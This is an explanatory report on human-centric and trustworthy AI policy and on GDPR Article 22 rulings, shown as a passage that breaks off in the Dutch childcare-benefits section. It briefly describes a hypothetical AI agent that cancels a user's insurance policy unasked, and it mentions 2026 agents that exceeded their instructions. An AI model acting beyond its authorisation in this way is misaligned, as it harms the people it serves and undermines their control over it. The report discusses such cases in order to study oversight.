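# Human-centric and trustworthy AI as a policy goal, and the worry that algorithms escape human oversight

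## What "human-centric", "trustworthy" and "human oversight" mean in AI policy

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 to govern the sale and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in its member states. Under Article 1, the law's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Governments have used "human-centric" and "trustworthy" to describe the AI they want since about 2018. One of the main reasons they give is the fear that algorithms will decide or act without effective human control.

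On its own, the purpose sentence commits anyone to very little. It helps courts and regulators interpret the rest of the Act, which contains the duties. The Act bans some practices, sets transparency rules, and imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, whose use in a listed field or product triggers the strictest duties short of a ban. The European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions as first adopted, has 68 entries, including "deep fake" and "floating-point operation", but it does not define "human-centric", "trustworthy" or "human oversight". The EU did not change the purpose sentence when it amended the Act in July 2026. The text of *Article 1* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows a single change, in a later point about support for smaller firms.

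To "promote the uptake" of AI is to try to increase its use, and only the adjectives "human-centric" and "trustworthy" specify which AI the law is meant to promote. If they have no particular meaning, the sentence is a mandate to promote AI of any kind.

### Three readings of "human-centric"

The AI Act comes closest to defining "human-centric" in Recital 6 of its preamble, which describes AI as "a tool for people", with human well-being as the final aim. The wording follows the 2019 policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, added that AI is "not an end in itself". On this reading, an AI system is human-centric if it makes people better off.

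Another reading puts rights first. The expert group behind the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines defined the human-centric approach as one that keeps human values central "by ensuring respect for fundamental rights". Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centricity in AI governance*, quote that definition and argue that policy papers mostly use the term this way. They object that rights are only a minimum, since a government can respect everyone's rights and still fill public services with technology that does nobody much good. That is true, but courts already know how to decide rights cases, which gives this reading a practical advantage over talk of well-being.

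A June 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Data Portability Revisited* (2026), included a recital saying that AI "should not substitute human autonomy or assume the loss of individual freedom". Those words do not appear in the adopted Recital 6. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), a paper from the University of Lübeck, still interprets the Act as a whole as partly about people's ability to understand and control AI systems.

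Benefiting people, respecting their rights and staying under their control are separate properties, and a system can have one without the others. Suppose a city uses tax records to pay heating subsidies automatically. More poor households get the money, including many that would never have applied, so the system benefits people. If it also uses their medical files without any legal basis, it still breaches their rights. And if it wrongly refuses a family and no official can change the result, people do not control it. Conversely, a clerk who approves every payment by hand has full control but may still run the scheme badly.

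Governments have switched between these meanings without saying so. *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations* (Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma, 2022) compares the AI strategies of the EU and eleven countries. It finds that the EU based human-centricity on human agency, human oversight and a fair transition for workers in its 2018 and 2019 papers, but that the term meant little more than obeying human rights law in the Commission's later White Paper on AI. Finland made "human-centered" development one of the eleven action points in its strategy but never defined it, and applied the term variously to the well-being of citizens, the well-being of companies and the management of personal data. South Korea put a "human-centered" society in the title of its vision as early as 2016, also without explanation.

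Sigfrids and colleagues conclude that such a loose term has little practical value and invites "ethics washing", a show of ethical commitment that changes nothing. This criticism of the word seems fair, but it has less force when the term is taken to mean human control, because an inspector can check whether somebody can stop a system.

### Trust, trustworthiness and oversight

Trust is an attitude people have, and trustworthiness is the quality that would justify it. Babylon Health, a British company, supplied an AI symptom checker to a general-practice service of the National Health Service. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports that the UK's healthcare regulator raised concerns in 2018 that the checker had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks.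 A patient who took its advice at face value trusted a system that was not trustworthy. Conversely, patients might ignore a trustworthy checker, one that caught nearly every heart attack in careful trials, because they had read about the bad one. An advertising campaign to build trust would help in that case, but it would do damage if the checker were still missing serious conditions.

Policy papers often shift between trustworthiness, which is a property of the technology, and trust, which is an attitude of the people who use it. In its 2019 paper, the European Commission wanted AI that is "worthy of the public's trust". It also worried that citizens would be reluctant to use AI, and hoped that "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI" would give European companies a competitive advantage. Uptake depends on people trusting AI, whether or not it deserves their trust, while protecting them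 depends on the AI being trustworthy.

The EU's account of trustworthy AI comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), not from the Act's definitions. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and break this down into seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight.

Some philosophers doubt that machines can be called "trustworthy" at all. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) explains the difficulty before defending the notion. If trusting a system only means expecting it to perform, then "trustworthy" adds nothing to "reliable". If trust requires good will in whoever receives it, then calling software trustworthy is a category error, since software has no good will. Regulators don't need to settle this, because whether a system is lawful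 and robust does not depend on its motives, and people and organisations are accountable for it.

The two main parties in the Act are the provider and the deployer. In the European Commission's text, the provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or for free. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a software company sells a supermarket chain a program for sorting job applications, the software company is the provider and the chain, which uses the program to sort its applicants, is the deployer.

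Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, watch, correct, override or stop an AI system. The EDPS also asks for at least one person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm. Merely naming someone as the overseer does not meet these standards. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) summarises the EDPS's view that the overseer needs the power to override the system, the freedom to do so without fear of repercussions, enough information to judge a decision, and an interface that makes sense. How much of this a system requires depends on how it can affect people. The EDPS (2026) checklist reserves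 the most formal and fail-safe arrangements for high-risk uses and accepts lighter ones elsewhere.

### Three forms of the worry

In 2019, the European Commission explained that AI was new because machines could learn and "take and implement decisions without human intervention". This is the familiar form of the worry that algorithms escape human oversight. The same phrase is used for at least two other worries, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

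In the familiar case, no person takes part in the decision. For example, someone applies for a loan on a bank's website, software scores the form, and a refusal arrives within minutes. EU data-protection law calls this a decision based "solely" on automated processing, which a consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), explains as the absence of meaningful human intervention. The EDPS points out that people sometimes don't know a machine made the decision, and that this shifts the balance of power towards whoever runs the system.

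Sometimes a person takes part in a decision but cannot or does not exercise judgement. For example, a manager might receive 200 applications for one job, already ranked by software, and read only the top ten. She formally makes the choice, but the other 190 applicants are rejected on the software's ranking alone. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool called HART to classify suspects as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's assessment.

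One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output even when it is wrong. Expertise protects against it only partly. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. The other cause is lack of power. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no authority to change how the algorithm worked.

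The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect equivalent to an automated one. It does not reclassify every system that makes recommendations as automated. It proposes that where operators rely heavily on such a system, the deployer should treat it as though it were running alone and organise oversight accordingly.

The remaining worry is that a system will act outside what its operators authorised, or that they will be unable to stop it. This has become more pressing with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human input between them. For example, an agent asked to find a cheaper quote for your home insurance might find one and then cancel your existing policy without being asked, so that you are already uninsured when you read its summary.

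Older and much simpler automation can have the same problem. MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX, adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser automatically. As the EDPS recounts, Boeing assumed that the program would handle the routine part and the pilots the difficult part. But MCAS sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and the pilots, who had little training and little information about the program, hesitated or struggled to override it. This failure contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand control back to people in situations it cannot handle. Even a system that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless somebody has built in a way for it to stop and ask.

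Adding a person to the process solves the problem in the loan refusal. The manager with two hundred applications is already part of the process and instead needs time, information and permission to disagree. For the insurance agent, the useful measures come earlier and include limits on what the software can do without approval and a reliable way to stop it.

### Principles and rules

"Human-centric" and "trustworthy" describe results without specifying how to achieve them. This is typical of principle-based governance, in which regulation states the outcome or value to be secured and leaves the means to those regulated. The alternative is a detailed rule, which requires or forbids a specific act. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *From Principles to Rules* with driving speeds. A limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. The legislator decides in advance what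 is allowed, and a camera can check compliance. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle, so drivers must work out what it requires in the circumstances, and someone judges afterwards, case by case, whether they got it right.

In a benefits office that uses software to decide claims, the principle might be that people must be able to override the system, and the rule might be that two named officers must sign every refusal before it goes out.

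An inspector can check the rule by pulling some files and looking for the signatures. The office knows exactly what it has to do, but it can also do no more than that. Two officers could sign four hundred refusals in a morning without reading any of them, and the office would still comply. The principle covers this abuse, because officers with no time to read a file are not able to override anything. But the inspector then has to argue about how much time is enough, and the office cannot be certain beforehand that it complies. If the office later replaces the software with an AI agent that gathers documents, writes to employers and adjusts payments over several weeks, the principle applies from the first step, while the rule does not apply until there is a refusal at the end.

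Schuett and colleagues find a similar trade-off in regulation generally. Rules give certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, and a regulator can write them before anyone knows which conduct is adequate, but they create uncertainty and shift some of the responsibility onto the regulated firm. Schuett and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum. For the most advanced AI, they recommend starting with mostly principles, under close supervision, and adding more rules as knowledge improves.

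In 2019, the European Commission responded to worries about control over AI mainly with broad principles. It expected machines that decide without people to become standard in everything from phones to cars, and nobody had a tested list of what their makers should do. Data-protection law already contained some binding rules. For the rest, the Commission turned to ethics guidelines that created no new legal obligations.

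### Seven cases, 2018 to 2026

Seven cases show what became of those principles. Together they cover all three forms of the worry and both styles of regulation. Each has left a public record, such as a legal text, an official inquiry, experimental results or an incident report, that can be checked against the policy language.

Europe's data-protection rule on solely automated decisions covers cases where no human is involved. Welfare systems in Australia and the Netherlands show what happens to people when officials are no longer involved in a calculation, and when officials stay in the process but fail to correct it. The EU's 2019 guidelines and the international principles from Japan, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the Council of Europe try to address every form of the worry in general terms. Experiments on human overseers test whether people who are present exercise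 judgement. The EU AI Act tries to make overseers capable of the job by turning oversight of high-risk systems into a legal duty. The AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 are the clearest case of systems doing things their operators had not authorised.

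## Europe's rule against decisions made solely by machines

France wrote a rule against decisions by machine into its data-protection law of January 1978. The law followed a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link files on citizens through a single identity number. Article 1 required computing to serve every citizen, much as policy papers now call for "human-centric" AI. Article 2 barred courts from basing a ruling that assessed someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person's personality. But public offices and private firms could use such a profile, provided it was not the only basis for their decision.

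The EU later adopted the weaker version for everyone. Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission gave two reasons for this right while drafting the directive. In 1990 it wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose the chance to do so when an institution judges them only by their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's output looks so objective that an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The word "solely" did not clearly cover this second case, because an official who defers to the computer is still taking part in the decision, at least on paper.

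Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced the 1995 rule and kept the word.

### What Article 22 covers

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, the judges identified three conditions that must all hold for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly. The regulation's preamble gives two examples that meet all three conditions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.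 A shop website's choice of which shoes to show you first would normally fail the third condition.

Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person concerned, when national or EU law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. Organisations that rely on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not list these rights for decisions that a law authorises, but the judges held that the authorising law must provide them too. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

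Article 22 does not give people an unconditional right to have a human decide. A bank that qualifies for an exception may let its software refuse every applicant below a certain score, as long as a person reviews a refusal if the applicant asks.

Although the article also describes its protection as a "right", the CJEU called the rule a "prohibition in principle", which an organisation can break even if nobody complains. The court rejected the reading that the rule helps only those who invoke it.

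But the word "solely" left an obvious loophole. If an employee presses a button before each refusal goes out, the firm can claim that a human made the decision, so it needs no exception to the rule and owes no review. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a barristers' chambers, describes the qualification as a long-standing concern. Europe's data-protection authorities tried to address it in joint guidance finalised in 2018, which said that reviewers count only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. That test is sensible, but guidance does not bind a court. The problem extends beyond Europe, since Ben Green's 2022 survey of oversight policies found others that restrict only "solely" automated decisions.

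### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the result to banks and other businesses. In the case that reached the CJEU, a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

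OQ complained to the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse in 2018, lost in 2020 and appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law that would leave her without the explanation she had a right to. If the bank alone made the decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain the logic of the score. The bank might have to explain it but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

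A scholarly note on the judgment, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, points out that a bank employee made the final refusal. On a literal reading of "solely", the rule could therefore have been held not to apply.

The CJEU avoided the problem by holding that the earlier step of calculating the score was itself a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The calculation was fully automated, so the second condition was met, whatever the bank employee did afterwards. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges said that treating the score as mere preparation would create a risk that the rule could be circumvented.

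As a result, scoring of this kind is illegal unless one of the three exceptions applies. Germany had a law on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was sufficient, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU added that no national law can authorise scoring in disregard of the GDPR's general requirements, such as accuracy and fairness.

The ruling is good for people in OQ's position, who can now demand answers from the company that has them. But it also, oddly, makes a scoring agency's legal position depend on how its customers use the score, which the agency may not know. Suppose an agency sells the same score to two banks, one of which refuses everyone below a cut-off while the other treats the score as one factor among ten. On the CJEU's reasoning, the score is a prohibited decision when it goes to the first bank but ordinary information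 when it goes to the second. The ruling also leaves open how much a human reviewer has to do before a decision stops being solely automated, because the judges didn't need to assess the bank employee's work.

### When human review is only symbolic

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had assessed this in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs over the algorithms they used to manage, fine and dismiss drivers. Fountain Court (2023), another barristers' chambers, reports that Uber argued that its staff had checked the algorithm's decisions. The lower court had accepted this defence, but the appeal judges found on the facts that the review was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". They therefore treated the decisions as solely automated.

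Of these cases, this ruling addresses the loophole most directly, because the judges looked at what the reviewers had contributed rather than whether the company employed any. The test is also practical, since the GDPR already requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. A company that relies on human review should be able to show what its reviewers read, how long they took and how often they changed the result. However, this was a national court ruling on particular facts, and courts in other member states do not have to follow it.

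The companies also tried to keep their methods secret. The court held that a company cannot use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. Uber was slow to comply. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to pay dismissed drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

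### What explanation people can demand

When a decision falls under Article 22, a separate part of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The SCHUFA ruling let people use this right against credit agencies, but Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the ruling did not settle what the information must contain.

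In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand the decision and challenge it. Dun & Bradstreet has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can see which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, since few customers could understand a complex formula. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

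Suppose a company refuses a customer after recording three addresses for her in two years. If it tells her only that "we use advanced statistical methods to assess risk", she has nothing to argue with. But if it tells her that she would have passed with one address instead of three, she can reply that two of the addresses are the same flat, which the software recorded with different spellings.

Trade secrets do not remove the duty. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that the company can submit the protected information to an authority or court, which examines it privately and decides how much the customer may see. This is a fair compromise, but it is slow, and few people will go to court over a €10 phone contract.

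### One loan refusal with five different humans

Suppose Marta, a self-employed electrician, applies online for €8,000 to replace her van. The bank buys a score from a credit agency, which gives her 54 out of 100. The bank's cut-off is 60, so its website rejects her application two minutes later, without anyone at the bank having seen it. All three conditions hold, and the case is almost the same as the example in the GDPR's preamble. The bank needs an exception, most likely the one for contracts, and has to offer Marta a review by a person.

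Now suppose the bank has an employee, Tom, issue the refusals. Every morning he receives a list of 200 applicants below the cut-off and clicks "confirm all". Tom formally makes the decisions but contributes nothing to them, so under the Amsterdam court's approach they are still solely automated.

The bank then tells Tom to spend ten minutes on each file, but forbids him to lend to anyone who scores below 60. He may learn a good deal about Marta's finances, but he cannot act on any of it, so he does not count as a reviewer under the data-protection authorities' guidance.

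Next, the bank lets Tom overrule the score. In a year he sees 4,000 applicants below the cut-off and approves three. It is now arguable whether the bank's refusals are solely automated, because Tom may be deferring to the score, or he may be studying every file and finding that the score is nearly always right. This matters less to Marta than it used to, because of SCHUFA. A low score still almost always leads to a refusal, so the agency's calculation is itself an automated decision, and she can demand an explanation from the agency.

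In the last version, Tom telephones applicants and reads their bank statements, and he approves about a third of those who score below 60. He learns that Marta's low score comes from two phone bills she missed while she was in hospital, so he disregards it. He refuses her because her two largest customers have just gone out of business. Article 22 now covers neither the agency nor the bank, because the score no longer plays a determining role and Tom, who has the power to lend, has made his own decision.

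Marta still has no van, and she can no longer use Article 22 to demand a second look or contest the decision, as she could when the website refused her. That makes sense if Tom has done his job well, but the article includes no test of whether he has. If he were prejudiced against electricians, his refusal would still fall outside Article 22, although other laws might help her.

The phrase "draws strongly" sets no numerical threshold, and no court has said where the threshold lies between three approvals in 4,000 and one in three. A low rate of overrides is weak evidence without an estimate of how many scores were wrong.

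### Is a human decision worth having?

All these rulings are based on the assumption that a human decision, or at least the chance of one, is worth protecting. The Commission's "data shadow" argument from 1990 is still a good reason to think so. Software can use only what somebody has put into it. Marta's score included the missed phone bills but not the hospital stay, which Tom found out about because he could ask a question that was not on the form. People also have an interest in being heard by someone who can act on what they say. A person who loses a job or a benefit may reasonably want to argue with whoever is responsible, even if the result stays the same.

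In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the possible justifications for such a right, including accuracy and people's interests in participating and in receiving reasons. He concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Calibration means that a system's predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a lender's model gives a group of applicants an 80 per cent chance of repaying, about 80 per cent of them should repay.

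A hypothetical example shows why the objection is serious. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 12 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, while a well-tested model wrongly refuses seven. If the law requires loan officers to decide, five more of those 100 applicants are wrongly refused. They may get to speak to a person, but most of them would rather have the loan. Human judgement is not especially transparent either, since an officer who dislikes an applicant's accent can write "insufficient income" on the form.

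The difficulty with Huq's proposal is the testing. A bank finds out whether the people it accepted repay, but never whether the people it refused would have. Wrong refusals, the errors Marta cares about, therefore leave little trace in its records. A model can also be well calibrated across all applicants and badly wrong about self-employed electricians who have recently been in hospital. Marta can tell whether anyone has answered her letter, but she cannot check the model's calibration.

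Article 22 takes a middle position that is better than either extreme. Where an exception applies, a machine may make the decision first, and the person affected can then ask a human to review it. This keeps most of the gain in accuracy and still catches some cases that the form didn't cover. But the article doesn't guarantee that people know they can ask for a review, or that the reviewer is competent, and the compromise depends on both. The AI Act's later duty of human oversight partly addresses the reviewer's competence.

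### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The article currently begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Under the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it would instead say that such decisions are allowed when one of the three existing conditions is met. The proposal would also relax the contract condition. According to *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Arendt, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if the organisation could have taken it by other means.

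The Commission's stated aim is "greater legal certainty". In its explanation of the change, reprinted in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the Commission says that an organisation should not be prevented from automating a decision just because a human could make it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. There is a reasonable argument for the first point, since a human could read almost any loan application, given enough time. If that alone made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would hardly ever apply, and it is hard to see why the EU would have included it.

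European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network of civil-liberties groups, objects that the change would stop Article 22 from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. On its own, this is the weaker complaint, because "forbidden unless A, B or C" and "allowed only if A, B or C" permit the same decisions. The wording might still matter in doubtful cases, since courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

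The change to the contract condition is more important. Writing for EDRi, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. Marta's bank might once have struggled to show that it needed software to handle thirty applications a day. Under the new wording, it could sack Tom, design the service around instant answers and then say that automated refusals are necessary for the contracts it offers. Marta could still ask for human intervention afterwards, but the bank would have much less reason to keep anyone who knew how to provide it.

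Weakening the GDPR may also have effects outside it. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people such as Uber drivers separate rights to human oversight and review. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, accepts that a weaker GDPR would not repeal these rights, but argues that it could deprive workers of additional information and evidence they need to use them.

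The proposal met early resistance from the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to have removed the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026. Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary from 10 November, lists Article 22 among the changes in that position. This is consistent with EDRi's account but does not prove that the position leaves the article unchanged.

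The European Parliament also has a say, and its industry and civil-liberties committees share responsibility for the file. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported in late October that the Parliament had yet to adopt a position. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members have wanted to keep the existing ones. Negotiations with the Council cannot begin until the Parliament adopts its position, and the Commission's wording could still return as part of a bargain. For now, the 2016 text of Article 22 remains the law.

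## Two welfare systems that wrongly accused people, in Australia and the Netherlands

Two welfare systems from the same years cast doubt on the assumption behind the GDPR's rule, that people are safer when a human takes part in decisions about them. In 2015 the Australian government removed most of the human checking from its search for overpaid benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to pick out benefit claims that might contain errors, but an official still decided each case, without knowing why the algorithm had picked it. Both governments demanded large sums from people who had done little or nothing wrong.

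### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Claimants report their earnings to the welfare agency, Centrelink, which reduces that fortnight's payment accordingly. Robodebt's software compared these reports with the tax office's figure for the whole year. If the tax figure looked too high for what someone had reported, the software could divide it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight, a method called income averaging. It then recalculated the benefit, and the difference became a debt.

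Suppose a hypothetical benefit pays A$600 a fortnight. Claimants can earn A$300 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and each dollar above that reduces the payment by 50 cents. Jess has a warehouse contract from July to December that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, so she earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. When the contract ends, she claims the benefit for the next 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she has no income and receives the A$7,800 she is entitled to.

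The tax record shows only the A$26,000. The software divides this by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight, which is A$700 more than Jess can earn before her payments are reduced, so it calculates that each payment should have been A$350 lower. Over thirteen payments that comes to A$4,550, and Jess gets a demand for this amount even though she owes nothing.

If Jess had instead cheated, claiming payments for the 13 fortnights she worked and reporting no income, she would owe the full A$7,800, because at A$2,000 a fortnight she was entitled to nothing. The software would still calculate a debt of A$4,550, because her annual income and the number of payments would be the same. Averaging therefore produces the same wrong amount whether Jess was honest or not.

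Income averaging works for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy researcher who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the many claimants who do not work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are particularly exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

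Before 2015, a compliance officer who noticed the mismatch in Jess's records would normally have asked her or her employer for payslips, and the dates on them would have settled the matter. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but mainly when they could find no better evidence. Under Robodebt, Centrelink wrote to people asking them to explain the mismatch themselves, usually online. If Jess had moved house and never saw the letter, or could not find payslips from four years earlier, the software averaged her income.

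The law required the government to prove that Jess owed money, but in practice she had to prove that she did not, and nobody had explained the calculation to her. *Robodebt*, a paper by the Australian Greens, who opposed the scheme, reports that at the scheme's peak in 2017 the government issued 20,000 debt notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the debts. Much of the expected saving came from leaving out proper checks, which at that rate would have needed 2,000 full-time officers if each check took half a day.

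### What the Royal Commission found

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Greens' paper puts the number at 453,000. It also cites the official inquiry's figure for the scheme's net cost to the government, which was A$565 million after refunds and other expenses. The original estimate was a saving of A$1.5 billion.

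That inquiry was a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public investigation, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. She reported in July 2023. Her main legal finding was that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. Prime Minister Albanese quoted her description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in his statement the day she reported, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

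Holmes blamed people. In passages reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, she remarks on "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality" and describes "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal its lack of legal foundation. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department a draft opinion against averaging, and the department left it as a draft.

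The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of which concern this sort of evasion. It said the Department of Social Services should have to record any decision to leave legal advice in draft, along with the reasons. Anyone proposing a new policy to ministers should have to attach any advice on whether it needs a change in the law. The commission also asked for "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff, who were most likely to notice that the debts made no sense.

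People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected the use of averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued. Each win cancelled only that person's debt. The tribunal did not normally publish first-tier decisions, so the next person to receive a letter could not know that someone with the same problem had already won. Holmes recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant decisions and that the agencies alert senior officials to them. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

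The Australian government agreed in November 2020 to repay A$751 million that it had unlawfully collected, with A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. When the Federal Court approved the deal in June 2021, the government also had to accept declarations that some of its decisions were invalid, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the commission uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the average share is A$3,800.

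### The Dutch officials who could not see the reason

The Dutch state refunds part of what parents pay for childcare, from a third for high earners to as much as 96 per cent for people on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, so even honest parents regularly end up owing something. Politicians worried about fraud, and from 2011 the government made enforcement increasingly harsh and automated. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines one part of this, the "risk classification model" that the tax authority began using in 2013.

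The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to the Dutch lower house from the minister responsible for benefits, explains how the model worked. Staff built it from examples of claims that officials had already found to be correct or incorrect. The software looked for features associated with errors, such as a long distance between the family's home and the nursery, and gave more weight to those that separated the two groups well. Every month, before payments went out, it gave each pending childcare or rent claim a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims, and the number they reviewed depended on how many officials were available that month.

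One feature was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". A "no" raised the score, and people with both a Dutch and a foreign passport counted as "yes". Staff regularly retrained the model on new cases, and as it received more correct claims from foreigners, citizenship became less useful for predicting errors. Staff removed the citizenship feature from the childcare model in October 2018. But another feature, the age of a person's citizen service number, was linked to nationality. Someone who moves to the Netherlands at 30 has a newer number than someone of the same age who was born there. The ministry did not draw parliament's attention to this link until April 2022.

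An official, not the model, always decided whether someone was entitled to a benefit. *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (Azarkan and De Vries, 2022), a set of parliamentary questions and ministerial answers, records that the official received the claimant's citizen service number but no reason for the selection. According to the 2021 letter, officials did not know the risk score either.

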